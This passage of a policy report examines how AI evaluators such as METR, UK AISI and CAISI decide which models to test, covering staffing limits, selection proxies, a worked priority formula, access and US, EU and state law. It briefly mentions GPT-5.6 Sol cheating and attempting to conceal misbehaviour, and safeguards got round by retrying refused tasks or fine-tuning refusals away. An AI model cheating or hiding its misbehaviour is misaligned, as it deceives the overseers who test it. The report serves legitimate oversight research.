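| Work per model | Evaluations one team completes in a year | Coverage with one team | Teams needed for all 95 models |
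|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation of one week | 52 | 55% | 2 |
| One evaluation of two weeks | 26 | 27% | 4 |
| One evaluation of four weeks | 13 | 14% | 8 |
| Three evaluations of two weeks, one for each of three risks | 26 | 9% | 11 |
| One evaluation of 11 weeks | 4.7 | 5% | 21 |

Closing the capacity gap would take more than hiring a dozen people for four teams, partly because the formula spreads releases evenly over the year. Four teams with 95 models to test would be busy 91% of the time, which leaves little slack when several models arrive together. If releases came at random, standard queueing formulas put the average wait for a free team at a little over two weeks. Testing takes another two weeks, so many results would arrive a month after the model did. A fifth team would cut the average wait to two or three days. Prompt results therefore require funding teams that are sometimes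 idle, and more of them if releases bunch together more than chance would produce.

The number of weeks, *w*, isn't fixed either. It tends to rise as models improve, because evaluators need longer tasks, larger token budgets and more careful checks for cheating. Most models also pose more than one kind of risk, and a biologist can't stand in for a hacking specialist, so the 11 teams in the fourth row would be separate groups, each with its own queue. The last row uses the length of METR's study at Anthropic. With four people per team, as in that study, 21 teams would need 84 people, almost three times METR's staff in April.

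METR's own record suggests that yearly output is lower than the two-week figure implies. At that rate, one team working without a break would finish 26 evaluations a year, but METR published time horizons for 13 named models in 2025. Staff presumably did other work for much of the year, and some measurements must have taken longer than two weeks or gone unpublished.

### Which shortage matters most

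Doubling METR's computing would save perhaps half a day out of the one or two weeks a routine measurement takes, so computing is not what limits how many models METR can test this way. Computing matters more for the long tasks that AISI runs with tens of millions of tokens, and it will matter more for METR as its tasks get longer.

Money limits outsiders with ordinary research budgets. According to the Hugging Face article, one GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget, and comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each would cost over $150,000. The article includes government institutes among the evaluators who run out of money before they reach technical limits, but gives no budget figures for them. For METR, by contrast, the $320,000 for eight repeats of the leaderboard's exercise is less than half a percent of what it raised in six months.

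The time evaluators have with a model limits pre-deployment testing the most, since extra staff can't test a model they haven't received. This limit doesn't explain why evaluators skip models that are already public, such as the three missing from METR's log in May.

METR's main shortage therefore seems to be skilled staff. Nearly every step that extends the work from one day to two weeks involves someone's judgement, and the same staff have several other projects. METR was "investing heavily in hiring" early in 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February. By June it had recruited from leading doctoral programmes and moved some of its best contractors into permanent jobs. The $71 million should allow it to hire more people, but finding and training them takes time, so METR may not be able to run many more evaluations straight away.

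The shortage of good tests is almost as serious. By February METR considered its expanded suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models failed few of its tasks. In May METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Replacing easy tasks with hard ones is slow because somebody has to find out how long the hard ones take a person. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that it thought would take a person eight hours or more, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

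In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which should help for a while. One of them tested whether AI could take over some of this work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers scored the results. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

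## How evaluators rank models for testing

AISI and METR have both publicly explained how they choose models. Each explanation names a few factors that make a model more urgent to test and leaves the rest to judgement, and neither includes a scoring formula.

### Published criteria

In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute wrote that it chose which models to test by estimated risk. It based the estimate on the computing used for training and on "expected accessibility", meaning how easily people would be able to get and use the model. The institute described these as proxies and said it intended to develop more rigorous estimates. It said it would consider both openly released and restricted models.

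The two inputs can conflict. A closed model may have had far more training than an open-weight one that anybody can download, and the 2024 document doesn't explain which should come first. There may be a good reason not to publish an exact rule. AISI keeps the details of its testing methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results, and a developer who knew the cut-off for selection could similarly train a model to fall just below it.

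In a later post on the lessons of its first year, the AI Security Institute gave a simpler rule that left out accessibility. It had concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the state of the art in general-purpose ability. It could identify these in advance using scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to become more capable as developers use more computing power in training. The institute admitted that this approach could miss other risky systems, and said it wanted a better way to predict which models would make worrying jumps in ability.

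The later rule could miss some narrow models, which AISI counted as advanced AI in 2024 if they were highly capable and could cause harm in a particular field. A model built only for biology, for example, might be dangerous without ever approaching the state of the art in general ability.

AISI also has to decide which risks to test for, and this affects which models look urgent. It favours risks with the greatest potential for harm, subjects where government has special expertise, and work that others aren't already doing. A model with unusual skill in chemistry would therefore probably rank higher at AISI than at METR, which studies autonomy.

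METR tries to evaluate notable releases, but warns readers not to treat its list of time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. It tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. It also tests some models to answer a research question or out of curiosity.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives a reason to concentrate on strong models. METR measured the model's abilities and not its alignment because it thinks ability is currently the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control. A model that cannot carry out a long, difficult plan poses little threat even if it is misaligned. METR expects alignment to matter more as models improve. If so, ranking models by ability alone will work less well, because two equally able models could behave very differently.

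Epoch AI also tends to choose leading models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. They included the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch does not run its own time horizon tests. Its *METR Time Horizons* page takes the figures directly from METR, so it has no figures for models that METR skips.

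### What METR left out

In August 2026, METR's page still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR cited its limited capacity and the long time that can pass between starting a measurement and publishing it, but it did not explain why these three models were missing.

GPT-5.5 was missing even though it was certainly important. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, describes GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview as showing some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing. METR itself had also tested GPT-5.5 on a different question, as one of six models it asked to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise.

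GPT-5.5 appears to have been skipped in one METR record and tested in another. An outsider can't tell from the list whether its time horizon is missing because METR never started the measurement, because staff were still reviewing the runs, or because the result was unusable. METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. By May, such estimates were getting difficult to produce for the strongest models, because the task suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

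METR's January 2026 revision shows its priorities more clearly, because METR had to decide which old models were worth testing again. METR had time horizons for 33 models under its original suite and re-estimated only 14 of them with the new tasks and software. It gave three kinds of reason for leaving models out:

- Some were no longer publicly available.
- Some, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed major changes to their scaffolds.
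- Some had been far from the frontier when they came out, so they were unlikely to change the estimated trend.

The resulting sample leaned heavily towards state-of-the-art models. By METR's count, they made up 11 of the 14 models in the new set (79%), compared with 17 of the original 33 (52%). This suited METR's purpose, which was to estimate how fast the best models were improving, but it would be less suitable for a regulator who wanted to know about every model still in wide use.

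When evaluators revise a test suite, the old scores of models they don't retest also become harder to use. Under the new suite, GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 114 minutes under the old suite and got no new estimate in January, so it couldn't be compared precisely with GPT-5's revised score.

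METR tested some of the omitted models later. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the second-highest old score of the recent models in METR's comparison, 173 minutes, but no new score in January. METR added it on 3 February, according to its log. By October, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks, the same number of tasks as in METR's January suite. The set of comparable models had evidently grown well beyond 14.

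### How good are the proxies?

Evaluators test models to find out how dangerous they are, so the ranking has to rely on things that are easier to observe than danger.

**Training compute** is attractive because a developer knows it, at least roughly, before anyone has tested the model. Some laws use compute thresholds for similar reasons. But leading developers often keep the figure secret, so outsiders must estimate it, and the level of ability it indicates changes as training methods improve. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster at about the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem before answering, often by rewarding them for answers that a computer can check. If better methods produce more ability from the same compute, a threshold based on older models will be too high.

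Epoch's evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and it warns that the speed-up may not extend to other work. The timing also doesn't prove that reasoning models caused the speed-up. Still, training compute clearly doesn't measure how much a model improves when it is allowed to think for longer. The best models did far better on AISI's hacking tasks when AISI raised the token limit, with no change in their training compute.

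Low compute can also be misleading. Removing a model's refusals may take very little additional training, and the modified copy keeps most of what the original could do. An evaluator who counted only the extra training would rank the copy near the bottom of the list.

**Benchmark rank** is closer to what evaluators want to know, but someone has to run the benchmark first, and for a new closed model that is often the developer. When METR could not get a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, it used other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This approach is reasonable, but trends are least useful when a model makes an unusual jump, as GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview did in hacking.

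Rank also doesn't show how far apart models are. Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. An evaluator who treated every tenfold increase as equally alarming would give too much priority to the easier one.

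A model that ranks high in one field may not rank high in another. METR found similar growth in time horizons across several fields, but the horizons themselves differed widely. A model can also rank first without passing a particular threshold. Hong found that none of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A ranking can't show whether a model can do a specific dangerous thing, which is what a safety evaluator usually needs to know.

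**The number of users** is a good guide to harms that grow with ordinary use, such as biased career advice. A chatbot that gives bad advice to one user in a thousand affects ten people if it has ten thousand users and a million if it has a billion. The number of users is a poor guide to deliberate attacks, where one competent criminal may be enough. User counts are least reliable for open-weight models, since nobody can see how many people are running copies on their own machines.

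**Openness** matters because a developer can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights. It also can't monitor every user or ban the dangerous ones, and users can remove the model's safeguards. AISI had little trouble with safeguards when it tested recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some hacking tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but AISI got past the refusals by retrying those tasks a few times.

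Openness alone is a bad way to pick models to test, because most open-weight models probably can't do anything very dangerous. It works better as a reason to give capable models higher priority. AISI used it roughly this way in its July study, which reported on the two models that had seemed likely, when they were released, to be the best open-weight models at hacking.

**Novelty** is the hardest of these to judge in advance, because a developer can call a large change a minor version or give a small change a new name. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that on its hardest simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. An evaluator who had tested only 5.6 and assumed that GPT-6 was similar would have been badly wrong, though the same assumption about GPT-6 and 6.2 would have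 been right. The version numbers happened to match the size of the change here, but they may not elsewhere. Evaluators would do better to ask what the developer changed, which is also the main question when deciding whether to retest an update.

### Why evaluators start with the frontier

If new dangers usually appear first in the strongest models, evaluators who test those models will find the dangers early. They will also learn roughly what other developers' weaker models will be able to do later. The amount of warning depends on how far behind those weaker models are.

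AISI's July study measured that gap for hacking. It compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight were for experts with a decade or more. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a set of simulated networks, including The Last Ones, where the attack takes 32 steps across about 20 connected machines. Each model attacked this network ten times.

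| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

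AISI estimates the gap at four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 well but understates the gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model that was already seven months old and had not itself been at the frontier for hacking. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't always tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

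The short-task result looks fairly solid. The main comparison capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which could have limited some models more than others. AISI repeated the comparison with a cap of 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 tasks, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

These gaps are a good reason to test frontier models first. Anyone who tested Claude Opus 4.6 thoroughly in February would have had a fair idea of what GLM-5.2 could do on narrow hacking tasks in June. Companies would have had those four months to fix weaknesses before attackers could download a model of similar ability. If evaluators had spent the spring on weaker models and waited for GLM-5.2, they would have learned the same thing too late.

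The warning can be shorter than the study implies. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the release. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

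AISI had reported only in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. The gap was therefore about three months when measured by first success. It was longer when measured by reliability, since the best closed models completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts. A defender might reasonably worry about the first success, because an attacker with a cheap model can keep trying.

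Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that GLM-5.3, a newer model, is six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's index of hacking ability, which is at the long end of AISI's range. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. Together, the estimates suggest that once a closed frontier model shows a hacking ability, evaluators have roughly half a year, and sometimes much less, before open-weight models match it.

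This argument is limited because both studies cover only hacking, and AISI says its results don't support conclusions about other abilities. In biology, open-weight models might trail by a few weeks or by two years. Even within hacking, AISI has found that performance varies greatly between specialisms, so an average can hide the fact that a model has almost caught up in a dangerous specialism. AISI's study also doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

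The other limit is that equally capable models can pose different risks. Anthropic can watch for misuse of Claude Opus 4.6 and block an account, but Z.ai can't do this for every copy of GLM-5.2, which is an open-weight model. The open-weight models also cost less to run. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attack on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Testing a closed model early can warn evaluators about what open-weight models will later be able to do, but not about how easily people will be able to misuse them.

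It also gives little information about how the later model will behave. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, and OpenAI shared incidents that included attempts to conceal misbehaviour. Another company's model could be equally capable without those habits, or with worse ones.

Testing the frontier first is therefore a good way to find new abilities, but it doesn't justify ignoring the best open-weight models. AISI doesn't ignore them, though it hasn't covered the whole frontier either. The results it published in December for its hardest network came only from OpenAI's models, and it expects to test other companies' models on that network in the future.

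### A worked example

A simple score shows how evaluators might combine these considerations:

priority = (probability of danger × reach) / cost

The probability is the evaluator's estimate, before testing, of how likely the model is to have a dangerous ability. Reach is a rough measure of how many people could misuse that ability, allowing for safeguards. Cost is the number of weeks the evaluation would take. All the numbers below are invented.

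A closed frontier model has a 0.20 probability of being dangerous and a reach of 1, and takes 4 weeks to test, so its score is 0.20 × 1 / 4 = 0.05. An open-weight model has a probability of 0.08 and a reach of 3, and takes 2 weeks to test, so it scores 0.08 × 3 / 2 = 0.12. A minor update to an existing model scores 0.02 × 1 / 1 = 0.02. The evaluator should apparently test the open-weight model first, even though it is less than half as likely to be dangerous as the closed one.

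That order is easy to change:

| Change to the assumptions | Closed frontier model | Open-weight model | Minor update | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 | Open-weight |
| Open-weight reach is 1, not 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Closed |
| Testing the closed model takes 1.5 weeks, not 4 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.02 | Closed |
| The closed model could do three times as much harm | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.02 | Closed |
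| The update has a 0.15 probability of danger, not 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.15 | Update |
| Ignore cost | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.02 | Open-weight |

The second row matters most for the argument about openness. With the other numbers fixed, the open-weight model ranks first whenever its reach is more than 1.25 times the closed model's. That threshold is easy to meet if users can remove its safeguards. The estimated probability of danger is more likely to be wrong. If the evaluator lowered it from 0.08 to 0.03, the open-weight model would score 0.045 and rank below the closed one.

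The fourth row adds the severity of the harm, which the basic formula leaves out. A model that could help someone steal passwords and a model that could help someone start an epidemic shouldn't get the same score just because they are equally likely to be dangerous. But severity is even harder to estimate than probability, and an evaluator can put almost any model first by assigning a large enough number to its worst outcome.

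Dividing by testing time can also lead an evaluator to skip the model most likely to be dangerous, which here is the closed model. With only four weeks available, an evaluator following the original scores would test the open-weight model and the minor update, and have a week left over. If this happened every month, long frontier evaluations would never get done, so evaluators using such a score would probably want to set aside time for them.

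The formula also treats each test as if it provided information about only one model, which is where AISI's findings about the gap become useful. Suppose an open-weight model will match the closed one in six months. It will then have the same 0.20 probability of danger and a reach of 3, or 0.60 before dividing by cost. If testing the closed model now does a fraction *s* of the work of testing that future model, the closed model's score becomes:

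(0.20 + 0.60*s*) / 4

This is higher than the open-weight model's 0.12 when *s* is more than about 0.47, so evaluators should test the closed model first if doing so tells them at least about half of what they will need to know about its future open-weight equivalent. That seems plausible for hacking ability, where AISI has measured how closely open-weight models follow closed ones. It is much less plausible for safeguards, which evaluators would have to test again on the open-weight model.

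## How access and law decide which models can be tested

A ranking only helps with models the evaluator can access. The closed frontier model in the example above might warrant four weeks of testing, but if its developer won't share it before release, the evaluator has to test something else. Governments have also begun to influence who may test a model and when. Laws also affect which models are tested by placing duties on the developers of only some models.

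### Access before and after release

A developer can refuse any request to test a closed model before release. If it agrees, the evaluator may get a copy without safeguards, and a worrying result can still delay the launch. The developer also sets the dates and the usage limits.

Once a closed model is on sale, anyone with an account can test it without an invitation. But evaluators usually get the same safeguarded version as other customers, and their results come too late to affect the launch. The developer can also close their accounts. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

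Some released models are unavailable to most evaluators. When the US government let Anthropic restore its Fable 5 model in July 2026, it restricted the related Mythos 5 to approved American organisations, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy*. A European university would therefore have no way to test Mythos 5, even if that model were its first choice.

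Evaluators need no permission to test open-weight models. They can run their own copies for as long as they like. They can also get around the safeguards, as NIST noted when it assessed GLM-5.2.

| | Closed model before release | Closed model after release | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether an evaluator can test it | The developer, sometimes under government pressure | The developer, through its terms of use | The evaluator |
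| Whether results can change the launch | Yes | No, but the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model | No, and nobody can recall the copies |
| What most often gets in the way | No invitation, or too little time | Safeguards, usage limits and price | Hardware and staff |

Until a developer publishes the weights of an open-weight model, outside evaluators need the developer's consent to test it, as they would for any other private model. A test would be most valuable before publication, because publication can't be undone.

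### CAISI's agreements with five developers

The American centre, CAISI, has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, and their agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models from five major labs*. The other three companies joined in May 2026, and the government renegotiated the older partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

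The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as related research. NIST says developers often supply copies of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other parts of government can take part, and the testing can happen in classified settings, a level of secrecy few private evaluators could offer.

NIST's announcement does not mention a duty to offer every release, a minimum testing time or a penalty for holding a model back. It describes developers' post-testing improvements as voluntary. No federal statute requires developers to submit their models. A company with a CAISI agreement can apparently still decide which models to submit.

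The five agreements therefore don't show that CAISI has tested everything those companies have released. When NIST announced the agreements, they also left out other American developers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, names Meta and Nvidia among the companies building frontier models, and neither was one of the five.

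CAISI soon lost some of its influence. In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also told it to take down the announcement of the three new agreements. CAISI kept testing models internally. OpenAI and other companies urged the administration to preserve CAISI's role.

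### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed several agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for the government to examine powerful models early. The administration still hadn't published the framework in October, when the legal publication Lawfare ran *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. In that article, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

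The order itself gives a partial answer about coverage. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the procedure:

- Agencies develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it.
- The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
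- A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government can work together to choose those partners.

The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. Those partners may get the model before the public does, so the government could see it well over a month before ordinary users.

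The benchmark measures only hacking ability. A model that was unusually good at designing biological viruses but ordinary at hacking would seem to fall outside the definition, though the unpublished framework may be broader. The order doesn't name CAISI, and it mentions NIST, CAISI's parent body, only as one of the agencies to consult.

Open-weight models may be exempt. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying what three sources told Axios, reported that the framework covers closed frontier models but not open-source ones. The government can still test an open-weight model after its release, when anyone can download it. But an exemption would give up the chance of a warning before release, the only time one could stop the weights from spreading.

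The administration finished the framework by early August. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman, the chief executive, chose to say so. Outsiders can't list the models that were reviewed or compare them with the models that met the threshold.

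Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that large developers had previewed the framework's rules, while open-source developers were largely left out. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

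### How voluntary is the framework?

The order explicitly does not require a licence or approval to release a model. Just Security, a legal publication, argued in June that the president would have needed a new statute, or an existing power that the order doesn't invoke, to impose such a requirement lawfully.

But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same things. Fable 5 returned after 19 days, and Anthropic's commitments to the government included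 coordinating on future models.

Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

These episodes show that developers have strong reasons to cooperate, but they are weaker evidence that the government punishes companies for refusing a test. Anthropic already had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department when the same department cut off its models, and the dispute was about a weakness that other people found after release. Testing beforehand had not protected Anthropic from the order, and the government never published criteria that other companies could use to avoid one.

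### The British institute has to wait

In September 2026 the White House partly answered Conner's question about foreign governments. Its Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models before UK access*, which summarised a Politico report. A senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

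AISI did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organisations. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. Over roughly the same period, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that its relationships with developers still let it test models that represent large jumps in ability.

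AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and not Mythos 5.1 because it could get access only to GPT-6 Astra. Both models were candidates under AISI's own criteria, which focus on the frontier. A reader who saw only AISI's list of tested models might assume that its experts considered Mythos 5.1 less urgent.

The request also puts British tests later in the schedule. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence institute RUSI, had pointed out in June that the executive order puts the US government ahead of every other partner. If American reviewers take their full 30 days and the company wants to launch soon afterwards, AISI could have only a few days for testing, whereas METR's routine measurement alone takes one to two weeks.

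### An instruction to test Chinese models

Governments can also tell an evaluator what to test. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025, asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions. It also asked for assessments of the security risks of using foreign rivals' AI.

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek about two months later. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models trailed the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that their censorship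 and weak security could put users at risk.

The instruction influenced both which models CAISI tested and what it measured, including censorship and market adoption, which are unusual subjects for a safety evaluator. The report's wording was also political. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) noted that the report called Chinese models "adversary AI".

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI evaluated it that month. CAISI could work this quickly partly because the weights were public. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* judged the model the most capable from China when it was released. CAISI later assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and in July 2026 it examined Kimi K3 with AISI.

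CAISI published its assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on 23 July, more than a month after officials had told it to stop publishing. The ban evidently had exceptions. These reports include American models only as points of comparison, and CAISI's tests of unreleased American models have mostly stayed private. Readers can therefore learn far more from CAISI about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of models from its five partners.

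Tests run under a political mandate can still produce accurate results. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and reported that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race, according to a US government benchmark* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and cited an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. CAISI's figure is not far from the gap of five to seven months or more that Britain's AISI, which had no such mandate, measured for hacking. The claim that the gap is widening looks less secure, because it depends on which tests are included.

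An evaluator following the priority formula might have chosen several of these models without being told to. The mandate mainly affects which models CAISI doesn't test, because its staff have less time for American models when they spend weeks on a Chinese one.

### What the laws require

European laws and American state laws apply mainly to models above a training-compute threshold, but they do not give independent evaluators a general right to test those models.

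The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", and it is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model is an exception.

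The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market, which counts towards designation. This power could reach a model that took little compute to train but turned out to be dangerous or very popular, provided someone notices it.

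Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Developers can do this themselves. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can also demand access through a programming interface or by other means, including source code. It can use this power when the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026.

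Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to use independent outside evaluators, except in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out in 2025.

**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. They must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report the results when they release a new frontier model. They must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to involve any.

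**New York's RAISE Act**, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same two figures, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The version legislators passed in 2025 identified large developers by their spending on computing instead of their revenue. The amended act requires developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, but it does not require outside testing.

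| Rule | Which models or developers it covers | Outside testing | What falls below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP (presumed), or Commission designation | Not routine; the Commission can order its own | Smaller models, unless their abilities or a designation bring them in |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | Not required; developers must disclose any | Models with less compute, and most duties for smaller companies |
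| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations; revenue over $500 million | Not required | Much the same as in California |
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified hacking threshold | Government access, formally voluntary | Unknown, but reportedly all open-weight models |

A rough calculation shows how much falls below these lines. Training compute is about six operations per active parameter per token of training data. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to:

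6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American ones. DeepSeek built R1 and V3.1 from V3 with comparatively little extra training. The models the US government singled out as a national security concern in 2025 were therefore almost certainly too small to count as frontier models in California, and Europe would not have presumed them to pose systemic risk.

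Writing about the White House framework, Tech Policy Press called compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". It recommended combining any threshold, public or classified, with tests for dangerous abilities, checks for significant changes after training, and attention to how widely people use the model. Evaluators already rank models in a similar way, but this would take much more staff time than checking a reported compute figure.

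Congress could change the American position. The Center for American Progress described the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at a federal system. By 4 December 2026 there were three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

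### Who controls a shared evaluation

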